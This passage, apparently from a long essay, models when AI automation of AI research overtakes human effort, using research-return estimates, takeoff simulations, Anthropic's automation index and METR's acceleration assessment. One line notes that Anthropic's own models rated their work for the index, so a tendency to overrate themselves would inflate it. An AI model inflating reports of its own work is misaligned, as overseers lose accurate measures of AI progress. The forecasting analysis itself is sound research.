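Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting authors, which could bias their estimate of r in either direction. A count of only those who publish on language models misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. This does not bias the estimate if both groups grow at the same rate. If the neighbouring fields grew more slowly, total effort grew more slowly than the author count, and the true r is higher.

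The growth of training runs is a more serious problem here than for the crossover. Self-sustaining growth has to continue on a fixed stock of chips, and many past software gains appeared only because laboratories kept enlarging their training runs. If those gains stopped when computing power stopped growing, r could fall far below 1, towards the 0.1 implied by the scale-independent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found. Reliable evidence would have to come from a laboratory that kept its computing power fixed while its research effort grew, and no leading laboratory has done this.

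### Progress after full automation

Chan and colleagues model a laboratory where AI does all the research, with no bottlenecks from computing power or data. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to software quality, A. This follows directly for gains in running efficiency. For gains in training efficiency, the model assumes that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, which Chan and colleagues admit is questionable. Substituting A for research input in the research law gives

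dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. The growth rate of A is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if λ is greater than β. This is the condition r > 1 again, with r = λ/β.

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

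The speed of this acceleration depends on both the difference between λ and β and their ratio, r, but the data determine only the ratio with any confidence. Halving both gives a more believable λ of 0.7 and leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months instead of 17. Using Tadepalli's slower estimate of software progress, in which efficiency doubles every nine months, would double the time again (own arithmetic).

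The calculation starts from today's pace of progress, which is a cautious assumption because replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers would probably speed up progress at once. Davidson and Houlden include such a jump and estimate that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Even if r were below 1, progress could then be very fast for a while, though it would slow down from that higher speed instead of accelerating.

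An r above 1 can't last forever either. In the equation above, software quality becomes infinite after about 19 months, only weeks after progress becomes ten times as fast. Long before that, software would hit the limits of what any program can get out of a chip.

Davidson and Houlden place the limits on software efficiency between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of the first AI that can fully automate AI research. The estimate is partly guesswork. They think training such a system on 10^28 FLOP would be about 10,000 times less efficient than human learning, and they add possible gains beyond the human level. In their model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the limit.

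Under this assumption, self-sustaining growth may be brief. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, software efficiency can double 33 times before reaching it. But r falls to 1 after only five or six doublings, when efficiency is about 45 times its starting level (own arithmetic). Progress then begins to slow, although it may remain much faster than today. If r started at 2.4, acceleration would last for about 58% of the doublings.

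Davidson and Houlden nevertheless think there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. They define a year of AI progress as the combined gains from hardware and software in a year at recent rates. Because they hold computing power constant, all the gains must come from software, so three years of AI progress requires about six years of software progress at recent rates.

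### Several fields of research and the economy

Assuming fixed computing power is useful for studying software, but AI also helps to design chips and brings in money that companies can spend on research. Davidson and colleagues model these connections as a network of research sectors. In the technological feedback loop, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips run more AI researchers, who then improve both chips and software. In the economic feedback loop, automation raises output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

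A simplified version with two research sectors shows how the loops combine (own derivation). The supply of AI labour is software efficiency multiplied by FLOP per dollar and by spending on chips. If this supply rises by 1%, software efficiency eventually rises by r × f percent, with r and f for software research. FLOP per dollar rises by r × f percent, with the values for hardware research. Spending also rises, by half the automated share of the economy's cognitive work, if it grows in step with output and half of output depends on physical capital. All three increases add to the supply of AI labour, so growth explodes if

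r(software) × f(software) + r(hardware) × f(hardware) + ½ × f(economy) ≥ 1

If hardware and the rest of the economy are not automated, this is the same threshold as before. With r = 1.25 for software and an illustrative r of 5 for hardware, the sum reaches 1 when AI does 40% of software research and 10% of hardware research. Without hardware automation, AI would have to do 80% of software research. The last term also grows if companies invest part of the extra output in buildings and machines, because capital then no longer limits output. If capital grows as fast as output, the ½ disappears, and automating all the cognitive work in the economy would be enough even without better technology.

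Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, their model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that quantities such as output and automated research labour become infinite. That cannot happen in reality, so the six years are best read as the time until growth becomes too fast for the model to describe.

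Even a 5% share can decide the outcome if software alone is close to the threshold. Suppose r for software is 0.8. Automating all software research then gives a total of 0.8, and progress fades. Automating 5% of hardware research adds 0.25 if r for hardware is 5, and automating 5% of other cognitive work adds another 0.025. The total is then 1.08, which is enough for an explosion. The hardware loop works much more slowly than the software loop, because building factories and bringing new chips to market both take years.

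Davidson and colleagues also find that tasks AI can't do would not prevent the explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion about software alone. Chan and colleagues accept the result only in principle, because there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

This scenario is well past the crossover in software research. With r = 1.25 for software and the same values elsewhere, an AI that did 25% of software research and 5% of everything else would give a total of about 0.6. That AI would already add more to the growth of software research than hiring at the laboratories' current rates, but progress would still depend on human investment.

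### Limits to working in parallel

All these calculations assume that a laboratory can always speed up research by adding more researchers. The parallelisation penalty reduces the gain from each doubling by the same proportion, whether a laboratory goes from 100 researchers to 200 or from 100 million to 200 million. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, rejects this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He points out that no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, usually several times over.

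Trammell therefore adds a second input, which he calls parallelisation technology. It includes everything that helps researchers divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Examples include simulators that let engineers test many factory designs at once and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Research input can't exceed what this technology can handle, however many researchers there are.

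Trammell identifies two reasons why AI research is hard to parallelise. Training runs and experiments contain long chains of calculations that must be done in order, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and agree on directions, which becomes harder with a million of them. AI researchers might be much easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share everything they write. But Trammell expects this to be a one-time gain, after which the limit would again rise only as fast as the technology improves.

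This weakens any forecast based on past growth. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, self-sustaining growth on fixed inputs remains impossible in his model. But if it has improved faster, the usual conclusion that progress will explode no longer follows, because laboratories have never had to coordinate nearly as many researchers as full automation would bring. Chan and colleagues similarly concede that economists have validated these models only at growth rates of a few percent a year.

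After full automation, growth slows unless the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once rises fast enough (own derivation from the research law). Suppose this limit rises by θ percent whenever software improves by 1%. If θ is at least 1, the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers and has no long-run effect on growth. If θ is between 1/r and 1, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. At exactly 1/r growth is steady, and below that it slows down. Nobody has estimated θ, but with r = 1.2, a 1% improvement in software would have to raise the limit by at least 0.83% to keep growth from slowing.

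Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient, so laboratories could keep shortening them. Chan and colleagues add that developers can improve a model repeatedly after its main training run, which can currently take three months or more, instead of starting again each time. Trammell himself points out that AI could speed up research without adding researchers. It could develop better judgement about which ideas to try, and developers could design AI researchers whose thinking varies more than that of human researchers. Today's AI systems think more alike than people do, since copies of the same model tend to share the same mistakes.

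These replies suggest that the limit could rise quickly, but they don't show that it would keep pace with millions of new researchers. Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress they make in a fixed time. Fixing the time separates the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

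Toby Ord makes the related argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that automation can shorten the time one generation of AI takes to produce the next, by moving the work from human speed to machine speed, but cannot reduce it to zero. If each generation took at least three months and doubled efficiency, for example, software could improve by at most a factor of 16 a year. He expects growth to accelerate while the time between generations falls, then settle into a very fast exponential, and finally slow down as AI reaches absolute limits. Some feedback loops in AI development are already extremely short, but they improve only a small part of the process, and he thinks they would soon stop producing gains if the rest stayed the same.

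Neither argument changes the crossover much. At 20% or 25% automation and k = 1, AI adds only the equivalent of a quarter to a third more researchers, a number that laboratories can already coordinate. If a laboratory did reach the limit that early, hiring more people would be as useless as running more AI, and progress would come mainly from whoever found better ways to divide up the work.

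## From automated fraction to calendar time: simulations and their sensitivity

Converting a threshold of 20% or 50% automation into a date requires a forecast of how fast automation will rise. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the simulation behind his 2023 report, provides one by tying automation to the size of the largest AI training run. In half of its simulations, AI goes from being able to automate 20% of software and hardware research to all of it in less than 4.3 years. A crossover at 20% would therefore come roughly four years before the full automation of research. However, most of the inputs Davidson chose in 2023 have turned out too low.

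### One step of the simulation

Davidson assumes that 2020 algorithms could have learned any cognitive task with enough training, and that better algorithms only reduce the training needed. His best guess is that AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks after 10^32 FLOP of training with 2020 algorithms, and all of them after 10^36.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes a simulation built around three CES functions, for software research, hardware research, and the production of goods and services. Each combines human labour, effective compute and capital at the current level of automation, except that software research uses computing power for experiments instead of capital. Davidson's simple formula leaves out this input. The functions' outputs determine how much capital, computing power and automation the next step starts with.

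If the largest training run has just reached 10^32 FLOP, AI can do 20% of economic tasks and perhaps 40% of research tasks. The research share is higher because Davidson expects research to be easier to automate. There are nearly always enough chips to replace the people who do those tasks now, partly because Davidson assumes an AI researcher gets 60 times as much done as a person. That figure is the product of a factor of ten for speed, three for working around the clock and two for better motivation.

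Without AI's help, software efficiency would grow by 31% over the next year, FLOP per dollar by 23% and spending on the largest training run by 97%. Davidson estimates in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) that AI doing 40% of the research would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. Software efficiency would then grow by 56% and FLOP per dollar by 42%, so the three rates would add up to 195% instead of 151%. The largest training run would become 7 times as large in a year rather than 4.5 times (own arithmetic).

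On a straight line between Davidson's two thresholds, AI could now do 37% of economic tasks instead of 33%. Both figures would be somewhat lower on his curve, because the first increases in training unlock the fewest tasks. The four-point gain is small, but the next year starts with more automation, so AI speeds up research more than it did the year before. This example ignores delays in manufacturing better chips and extra spending from faster economic growth, both of which the simulation includes.

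Spending can't keep growing by 97% a year, because one training run can use only a limited share of the world's chips. Open Philanthropy's summary puts the growth in training from human investment alone at about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year at first, and 0.4 once that share stops rising.

### How much AI's help shortens the transition

Davidson ran five scenarios with and without AI automation. The table, from the *Takeoff speeds report*, shows how many years each run takes to go from 20% to 100% automation. "Short", "medium" and "long" refer to how far away full automation is. "Aggressive" inputs make the transition faster and "conservative" ones make it slower.

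| Years from 20% to 100% | Short, best guess | Medium, best guess | Long, best guess | Medium, aggressive | Medium, conservative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic tasks, with AI's help | 3.7 | 5.0 | 15.7 | 0.4 | 27.0 |
| Economic tasks, without | 16.5 | 14.0 | 63.6 | 0.9 | 46.5 |
| Research tasks, with AI's help | 4.4 | 5.5 | 18.0 | 0.6 | 32.3 |
| Research tasks, without | 8.8 | 12.5 | 56.8 | 0.9 | 49.4 |

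Davidson concludes that automation makes the transition about 2.5 times as fast. Across the ten comparisons in the table, the speedup ranges from 1.5 to 4.5 times. It is mostly smaller for research tasks, probably because that measure starts earlier, when AI does 20% of research rather than perhaps 40%.

If progress is 2.5 times as fast with AI as without it, AI accounts for about 60% of the progress made during the transition (own arithmetic). That share includes AI's effect on the wider economy, which pays for some of the chips. It is an average, with AI contributing much less at the start than at the end.

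To allow for uncertainty, Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. In the middle 80% of them, research took between 1.6 and 14.6 years to go from 20% to 100% automation. The next table shows how long software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and world output took to double as the economy approached full automation. Each figure is a separate median, so a column may not match any single run.

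| Doubling time in years | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software efficiency | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Almost all of the acceleration comes in the last few years before full automation. Five years before full automation, software improves only about a fifth faster than it did five years earlier. A crossover four years before full automation would be hard to spot in efficiency data, because software efficiency would still take around two years to double. At the pace of the example above, if bottlenecks raised the threshold from 20% to 35%, the crossover would come at least a year or so later.

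These dates refer to what AI could readily automate, and actual use may lag. Davidson expects only a short lag in AI research, where companies face fewer regulations and have no customers to win over. The lag would be longer in the rest of the economy, so he thinks the projections for world output are too fast.

### Which assumptions move the date

Davidson also varied one input at a time, from its conservative to its aggressive value, and ranked the inputs by their effect on the speed of the transition. The last column compares this with their role in the crossover fraction f*.

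| Rank | Input | Effect on f* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Training needed for full automation | none directly |
| 2 | Gap in training between 20% and 100% automation | only through how fast f rises |
| 3 | Parallelisation penalty, λ | cancels in the basic formula |
| 4 | Returns to software research, r | cancels in the basic formula |
| 5 | How much easier research is to automate than other work | none directly |
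| 6 | Strength of bottlenecks, ρ | raises f* when AI labour is plentiful |
| 7 | How far longer thinking can replace training | none directly |

The amount of training compute needed for full automation has the largest effect. When Davidson lowered its median from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median date for full automation of the economy moved from 2043 to 2033, and the transition from automating 20% of economic tasks to automating 100% shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

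Calendar dates depend on the returns to research, r, because r affects how much efficiency the research produces, whereas the crossover depends only on whether people or AI add more to the research. If r doubles from 1.25 to 2.5, human investment alone makes software efficiency grow by 62% a year instead of 31%, and full automation comes about three years earlier.

λ matters because automation makes research input grow faster than before, and λ determines how quickly efficiency responds. It doesn't affect the forecast for steady growth. Past data determine only the product r × λ, so if we assume a lower λ, we have to raise r to match.

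In hardware research, for example, Davidson expects the growth of spending to jump from 5% to 17% a year. With λ at 1, the growth rate of cumulative spending then takes about eight years to reach 10%. The delay is proportional to 1/λ, so with λ at two thirds the equivalent adjustment takes about twelve years (own derivation), by which time the whole transition might be over.

For a given full-automation requirement, a wider gap between the compute needed for 20% and 100% automation makes the transition start earlier but last longer. The table shows this for three gaps (own arithmetic). It assumes that full automation needs 10^36 FLOP and that the largest training run is at 10^28. Training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, and 2.5 times as fast after that.

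| Gap | Years until 20% automation | Years from 20% to 100% | Years until full automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 orders of magnitude | 12 | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 8 | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 4 | 4.8 | 8.8 |

With a wider gap, the transition takes longer, but AI starts helping so much sooner that full automation still comes earlier. Davidson's simulations give the same ratio as this example, with a transition two years shorter delaying full automation by three years. It delays 20% automation by five years, so if the gap is the main uncertainty, the crossover is harder to date than full automation.

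This trade-off holds only if the training needed for full automation stays fixed. But a large training requirement and a slow transition could have the same cause, such as AI having to practise tasks that take months. Davidson therefore links the two in his simulations, so a slow transition doesn't necessarily mean that full automation is near.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. It puts that milestone three to five years later than the project's previous model, made for the AI 2027 scenario. This is in large part because it expects AI to help less before coding is fully automated. The choice of model therefore affects the estimate of AI's contribution during the period when the crossover might happen.

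Davidson's simulation treats research as a long list of tasks, whereas this one divides it into coding, experiments and judgement. A CES function combines the coding done by people and AI. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a laboratory can run, and judgement about which are worth running determines how much it learns from them.

How much AI coding alone can speed up research is very uncertain. The model's 90% interval for research speed with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times normal. If coding and experiments have equal weights, these limits correspond to a ρ of −1 and about −0.13, roughly the range over which optimists and pessimists about experiment compute disagree.

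If AI coding has already made research 50% faster, another 1% of coding labour speeds up research by 0.25% at the lower limit and 0.47% at the upper limit (own arithmetic for a simplified version of the model). At the lower limit, most further growth has to come from more chips for experiments or from better judgement, so AI would probably become the main driver only once it also made better research decisions than people. That could be well after it had taken over most of the coding. Near the upper limit, coding alone could make AI the main driver.

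METR's time horizon measures the length of task that AI can complete. The date of full coding automation depends heavily on how long a horizon AI needs to replace human programmers, and on whether each doubling of the horizon comes faster than the last. Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person 20 hours, and the horizon doubles every 131 days. The table shows how long it takes to reach two possible values of the required horizon (own arithmetic, with illustrative values).

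| Horizon needed to automate coding | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 29 months | 22 months |
| 100 working years | 57 months | 32 months |

Making the required horizon a hundred times as long adds more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but less than one if it keeps shrinking. Nobody has timed people on tasks nearly this long, so there is little evidence on what horizon is required or whether the doubling time will keep shrinking.

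The model also relies on assumptions about how companies divide their chips between experiments and other uses. A laboratory without enough chips for experiments could ease the bottleneck by diverting some from serving customers, though it would lose revenue. Researchers who use AI to run more experiments may also develop better judgement through practice. AI would then improve human judgement before it could replace human judgement, and its share of the coding would understate its contribution. The model's developers accept that its treatment of coding is crude, and would prefer to represent how people delegate work to AI agents and review the results.

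### The 2023 assumptions against the record

Davidson expected investment to speed up once AI could do about 6% of economic tasks, worth some $3 trillion a year, but it sped up sooner. In 2023 he wrote that nobody could spend $100 billion on AI chips, because NVIDIA's revenue from data centres was only about $10 billion a year. By 2026, OpenAI alone had committed about $50 billion to a single year of computing power.

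The next table compares his inputs with the growth rates that Epoch AI, Tadepalli, and Ho and colleagues have since estimated.

| Input | Davidson's assumption in 2023 | Later estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software efficiency | 28%, rising to 31% | 92% to 179% |
| FLOP per dollar | 23% at first, then faster | 40% |
| Spending on the largest training run | 97% | about 121% |
| People in software research | about 20%, rising to 23% | 86% at leading laboratories, 21% in the whole sector |

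The 121% is calculated from the fivefold yearly growth in the computation used for frontier training runs, after removing the part due to better chips. It would be lower if companies also lengthened their training runs.

Davidson's staffing forecast was accurate for the sector as a whole, but software improved at least three times as fast as he assumed. On current evidence, he was wrong to halve the rate measured in image recognition, though some of the measured gains come from larger training runs rather than research.

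At these rates, effective compute in the largest training run grows by 1.1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. It would cross Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude in about three to four years, compared with the eight years he expected from human investment alone. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of human investment, since AI has already contributed to some of the recent progress. Growth may also slow when companies can no longer raise their spending so quickly.

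We can use the same rates to estimate where AI now stands on Davidson's scale. The largest training run at the start of 2023 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding growth since then, and software gains since 2020, gives about 4 × 10^29 FLOP by October 2026 with the slower estimate of software progress and about 9 × 10^31 with the faster one (own arithmetic). On Davidson's curve, AI can do 1% of economic tasks at about 10^30 FLOP and 20% at 10^32. His model therefore implies that AI can do less than 1% of economic tasks today if the slower estimate is right, and nearly 20% if the faster one is.

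He also foresaw that AI could make up for less training by thinking for longer. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times as large. Including this effect brought his best guess for full automation forward by about five years, which is partly why his median date is as early as 2043. Developers have since built longer thinking into their reasoning models, which supports this part of his forecast.

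### Objections to the simulations

Davidson's model leaves out training data. Larger training runs might achieve little if courts restricted the use of copyrighted books, or if AI-generated text crowded out human writing. Davidson acknowledges the omission but points out that it could bias his results either way. Data would slow the transition if the supply were hard to expand and speed it up if the supply were easy to expand, for example if AI could produce its own training tasks.

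A more basic objection is that scaling up 2020 methods might never produce AI that can handle unfamiliar problems. Progress would then depend on new ideas, which nobody could predict the timing of. This was a serious worry in 2023, but it has weakened as AI has learned to do longer software tasks. Davidson also considers a sudden jump near human level, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, and gives it a probability of about 6%.

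The simulation also assumes that when AI takes over a task, the people who did it move immediately to the remaining ones, but a programmer can't become a good research director overnight. If retraining takes years, early automation adds less to research than the formulas imply, and it takes longer for AI automation to overtake human investment as the main driver of total progress. The problem is smaller when AI takes over only part of a job, since the same person can spend more time on the rest.

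To allow for such frictions, Davidson estimates that the transition will take about 30% longer than the simulations suggest. He also raises the probability of a transition within a year by about ten percentage points, mainly because of possible jumps. Together, these adjustments widen the range of outcomes in both directions.

Another objection is that people will find new tasks as AI takes over old ones, so automating every task from 2020 may not automate all the work done later. Davidson replies that we can treat a new task as another use of an old task that AI can't do. The model already makes such tasks more important as automation advances, and a more negative ρ strengthens the effect. He finds this reply attractive but not fully convincing. It works if people mostly do more of what they already did, such as choosing between research directions, but less well if AI creates kinds of work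 that nobody did in 2020.

The model also leaves out the possibility that automating one task can make the next one easier to automate. For example, a laboratory that lets AI write its code may standardise its experiments, which AI can then run too. Davidson thinks that including this effect would make both very fast and very slow transitions less likely. A very fast transition would leave no time to reorganise the work, while a slow one would give companies years to prepare the remaining tasks for AI.

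His starting point is out of date too. He discarded any simulation in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. In 2023 this sensibly removed impossible scenarios, and it reduced the median gap between 20% and 100% automation from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the same filter could exclude the most realistic scenarios. Relaxing it would allow wider gaps again, with an earlier crossover and a slower transition afterward. An updated simulation should start from a measurement of how much research AI does today.

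## How much AI research is automated, and how much that speeds progress

The most direct measurement of how much AI research is automated comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Whether automation has overtaken human investment depends on what "led" means and how much the automation speeds up research.

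### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research work on a six-level scale that Epoch AI developed. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the levels. At AL0, the lowest, AI plays no part, and at AL5, the highest, it works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, but none had reached AL5.

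Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records for the index. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so any tendency to overrate their own work would inflate the index. Outsiders can't repeat the rating without the same records.

The index describes how people and AI divide each task, while the automated fraction f is the share of research that AI does. Estimating f from the index requires deciding how much of an AL3 or AL4 task to credit to AI. The credits in this table are illustrative.

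| Credit for AL4 work | Credit for AL3 work | Implied f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | none | 21% |
| 100% | none | 26% |
| 80% | 40% | 46% |
| 100% | 100% | over 90% |

At the labs' current growth rates, the crossover comes at an index value of 25% if automated tasks get as much work as human ones (k = 1), 40% if they get four times as much, and 77% if they get a hundred times as much. The same published value can therefore be above or below the crossover, depending on k.

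Anthropic weights tasks by staff time, which adds to the uncertainty. Suppose the weights reflect current hours, and people now spend a fifth as long on AL4 tasks as they did before automation. AL4 tasks would then have fallen from 64% of hours before automation to 26% today (own arithmetic).

How fast f is rising may matter more than its level. If AL4 work is a fair measure of f, f is rising by about 50 percentage points a year, well above the 22 needed to keep bottlenecks from raising the crossover threshold. With k = 4 and ρ = −0.5, hiring would add 73 points to the yearly growth of research input. More AI labour on the tasks AI already does would add 39, and newly automated tasks would add another 86, which puts AI clearly ahead of hiring (own arithmetic).

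But much of this rise may come from work that moved from AL3 to AL4, and AI was already doing part of that work at AL3. With a credit of 40% for AL3 and 80% for AL4, moving a quarter of all research from AL3 to AL4 in six months raises f by only 10 points, or 20 points a year, just short of the 22.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claims to have built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed human intervention. This figure doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's research consists of such tasks, so it can't be converted into f, but most of the successes look more like AL3 than AL4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*,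 OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

A small independent test also found that AI is further along in engineering than in judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to support a percentage, but they suggest that a laboratory could automate nearly all of its coding and still depend on people to tell good results from bad ones.

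### Why more code does not mean as much more progress

Code is the easiest research output to count. Anthropic reports that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also says Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

If each engineer's output is eight times as much code as in 2024 and people write at most 20% of it, each engineer still personally writes up to 1.6 times as much as in 2024 (own arithmetic). So most of Claude's code adds to what people used to write rather than replacing it. The automated fraction is a share of the work that existed before automation, so a share of today's code can be a poor guide to it.

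Coding is also only part of research. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. Such a constraint is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. If coding took 40% of a laboratory's time and became eight times as fast, the same research would take 65% as long as before, because the other 60% of the work would be no faster. The laboratory would get about 1.5 times as much done.

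Anthropic's study of its own workforce, published in October 2026, shows the same limit. In August, agents that employees directed worked six times as many hours as the employees did. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that these agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% in autumn 2025.

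In some teams, reading everything Claude produces could take more than half the working week, according to the Russian article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). According to the same article, agent hours measure running time, not useful work, and the study wasn't an experiment. Anthropic adopted agents while it was growing fast and changing its mix of staff, so some of the rise in output may have other causes.

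Even good code can have a limited effect on efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that splits its computing power equally between two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. If AI makes that algorithm ten times as efficient, the whole system becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. For example, low-level chip code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two.

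Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses Anthropic's code figures to argue for a more optimistic view of uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what researchers would achieve without it. He says this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

In a laboratory where coding used to take half of everyone's time, free and instant coding would let people do twice as much other work. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they would then have a use for only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that research can make good use of more code per idea, or that much of the extra code isn't very useful.

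If the code is as useful as before and people divide their time well, the increase implies an uplift of 2.7 to 2.8 for any ρ between −1 and 0. Even with much stronger bottlenecks, the uplift would be at least 2. If coding took only a quarter of the time, the range would be about 1.3 to 1.7 (own arithmetic).

The weak point is that the code may not be very useful. When code takes almost no effort to write, researchers use it to try ideas they would once have dismissed, and may find good ones no more often than before. Estimates of how long a person would have needed to do the AI's work have the same flaw. A researcher who used to draw two charts may now ask for fifty, and counting the time a person would need to draw the other forty-eight overstates the time saved, because no one would have drawn them.

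Kwa has also argued that nobody can rule out a twofold uplift at the leading laboratory, because the estimates vary so much, and I think he's right. But his rapid takeoff scenario also needs returns to research of around 1.6. At that value, growth becomes self-sustaining only when AI's share of growth reaches about 63%, and a twofold uplift requires a much smaller share.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

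Measuring progress directly avoids the problem of valuing code. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

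The main evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scale on which Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks. The Indian Express reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, and these affect the conclusion. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone using only public models could argue for a single jump in the spring followed by progress at the old rate.

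The estimate also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Infobae reports that METR itself cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving faster than on others, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

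METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, lists a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough as the alternatives. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think they explain why it has lasted.

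Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would show competitors how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research, but finds it hard to say by how much.

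Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose through the autumn. In its August risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document released with the model in September, reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Thezvi gives the estimate in that card as at least 1.5 times, and the one in the later Haiku 5.5 card as 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models, so the disagreement with Anthropic's estimates is smaller than it looks.

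Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at this factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and asks whether AI could plausibly have caused the increase. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's reviewers find it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

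Employees report far larger gains. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster to the same degree. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The reported gains may still be compatible with the smaller ones, because if AI made people 12 times as fast at 40% of their work and no faster at the rest, they would get about 1.6 times as much done.

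### From faster progress to research input

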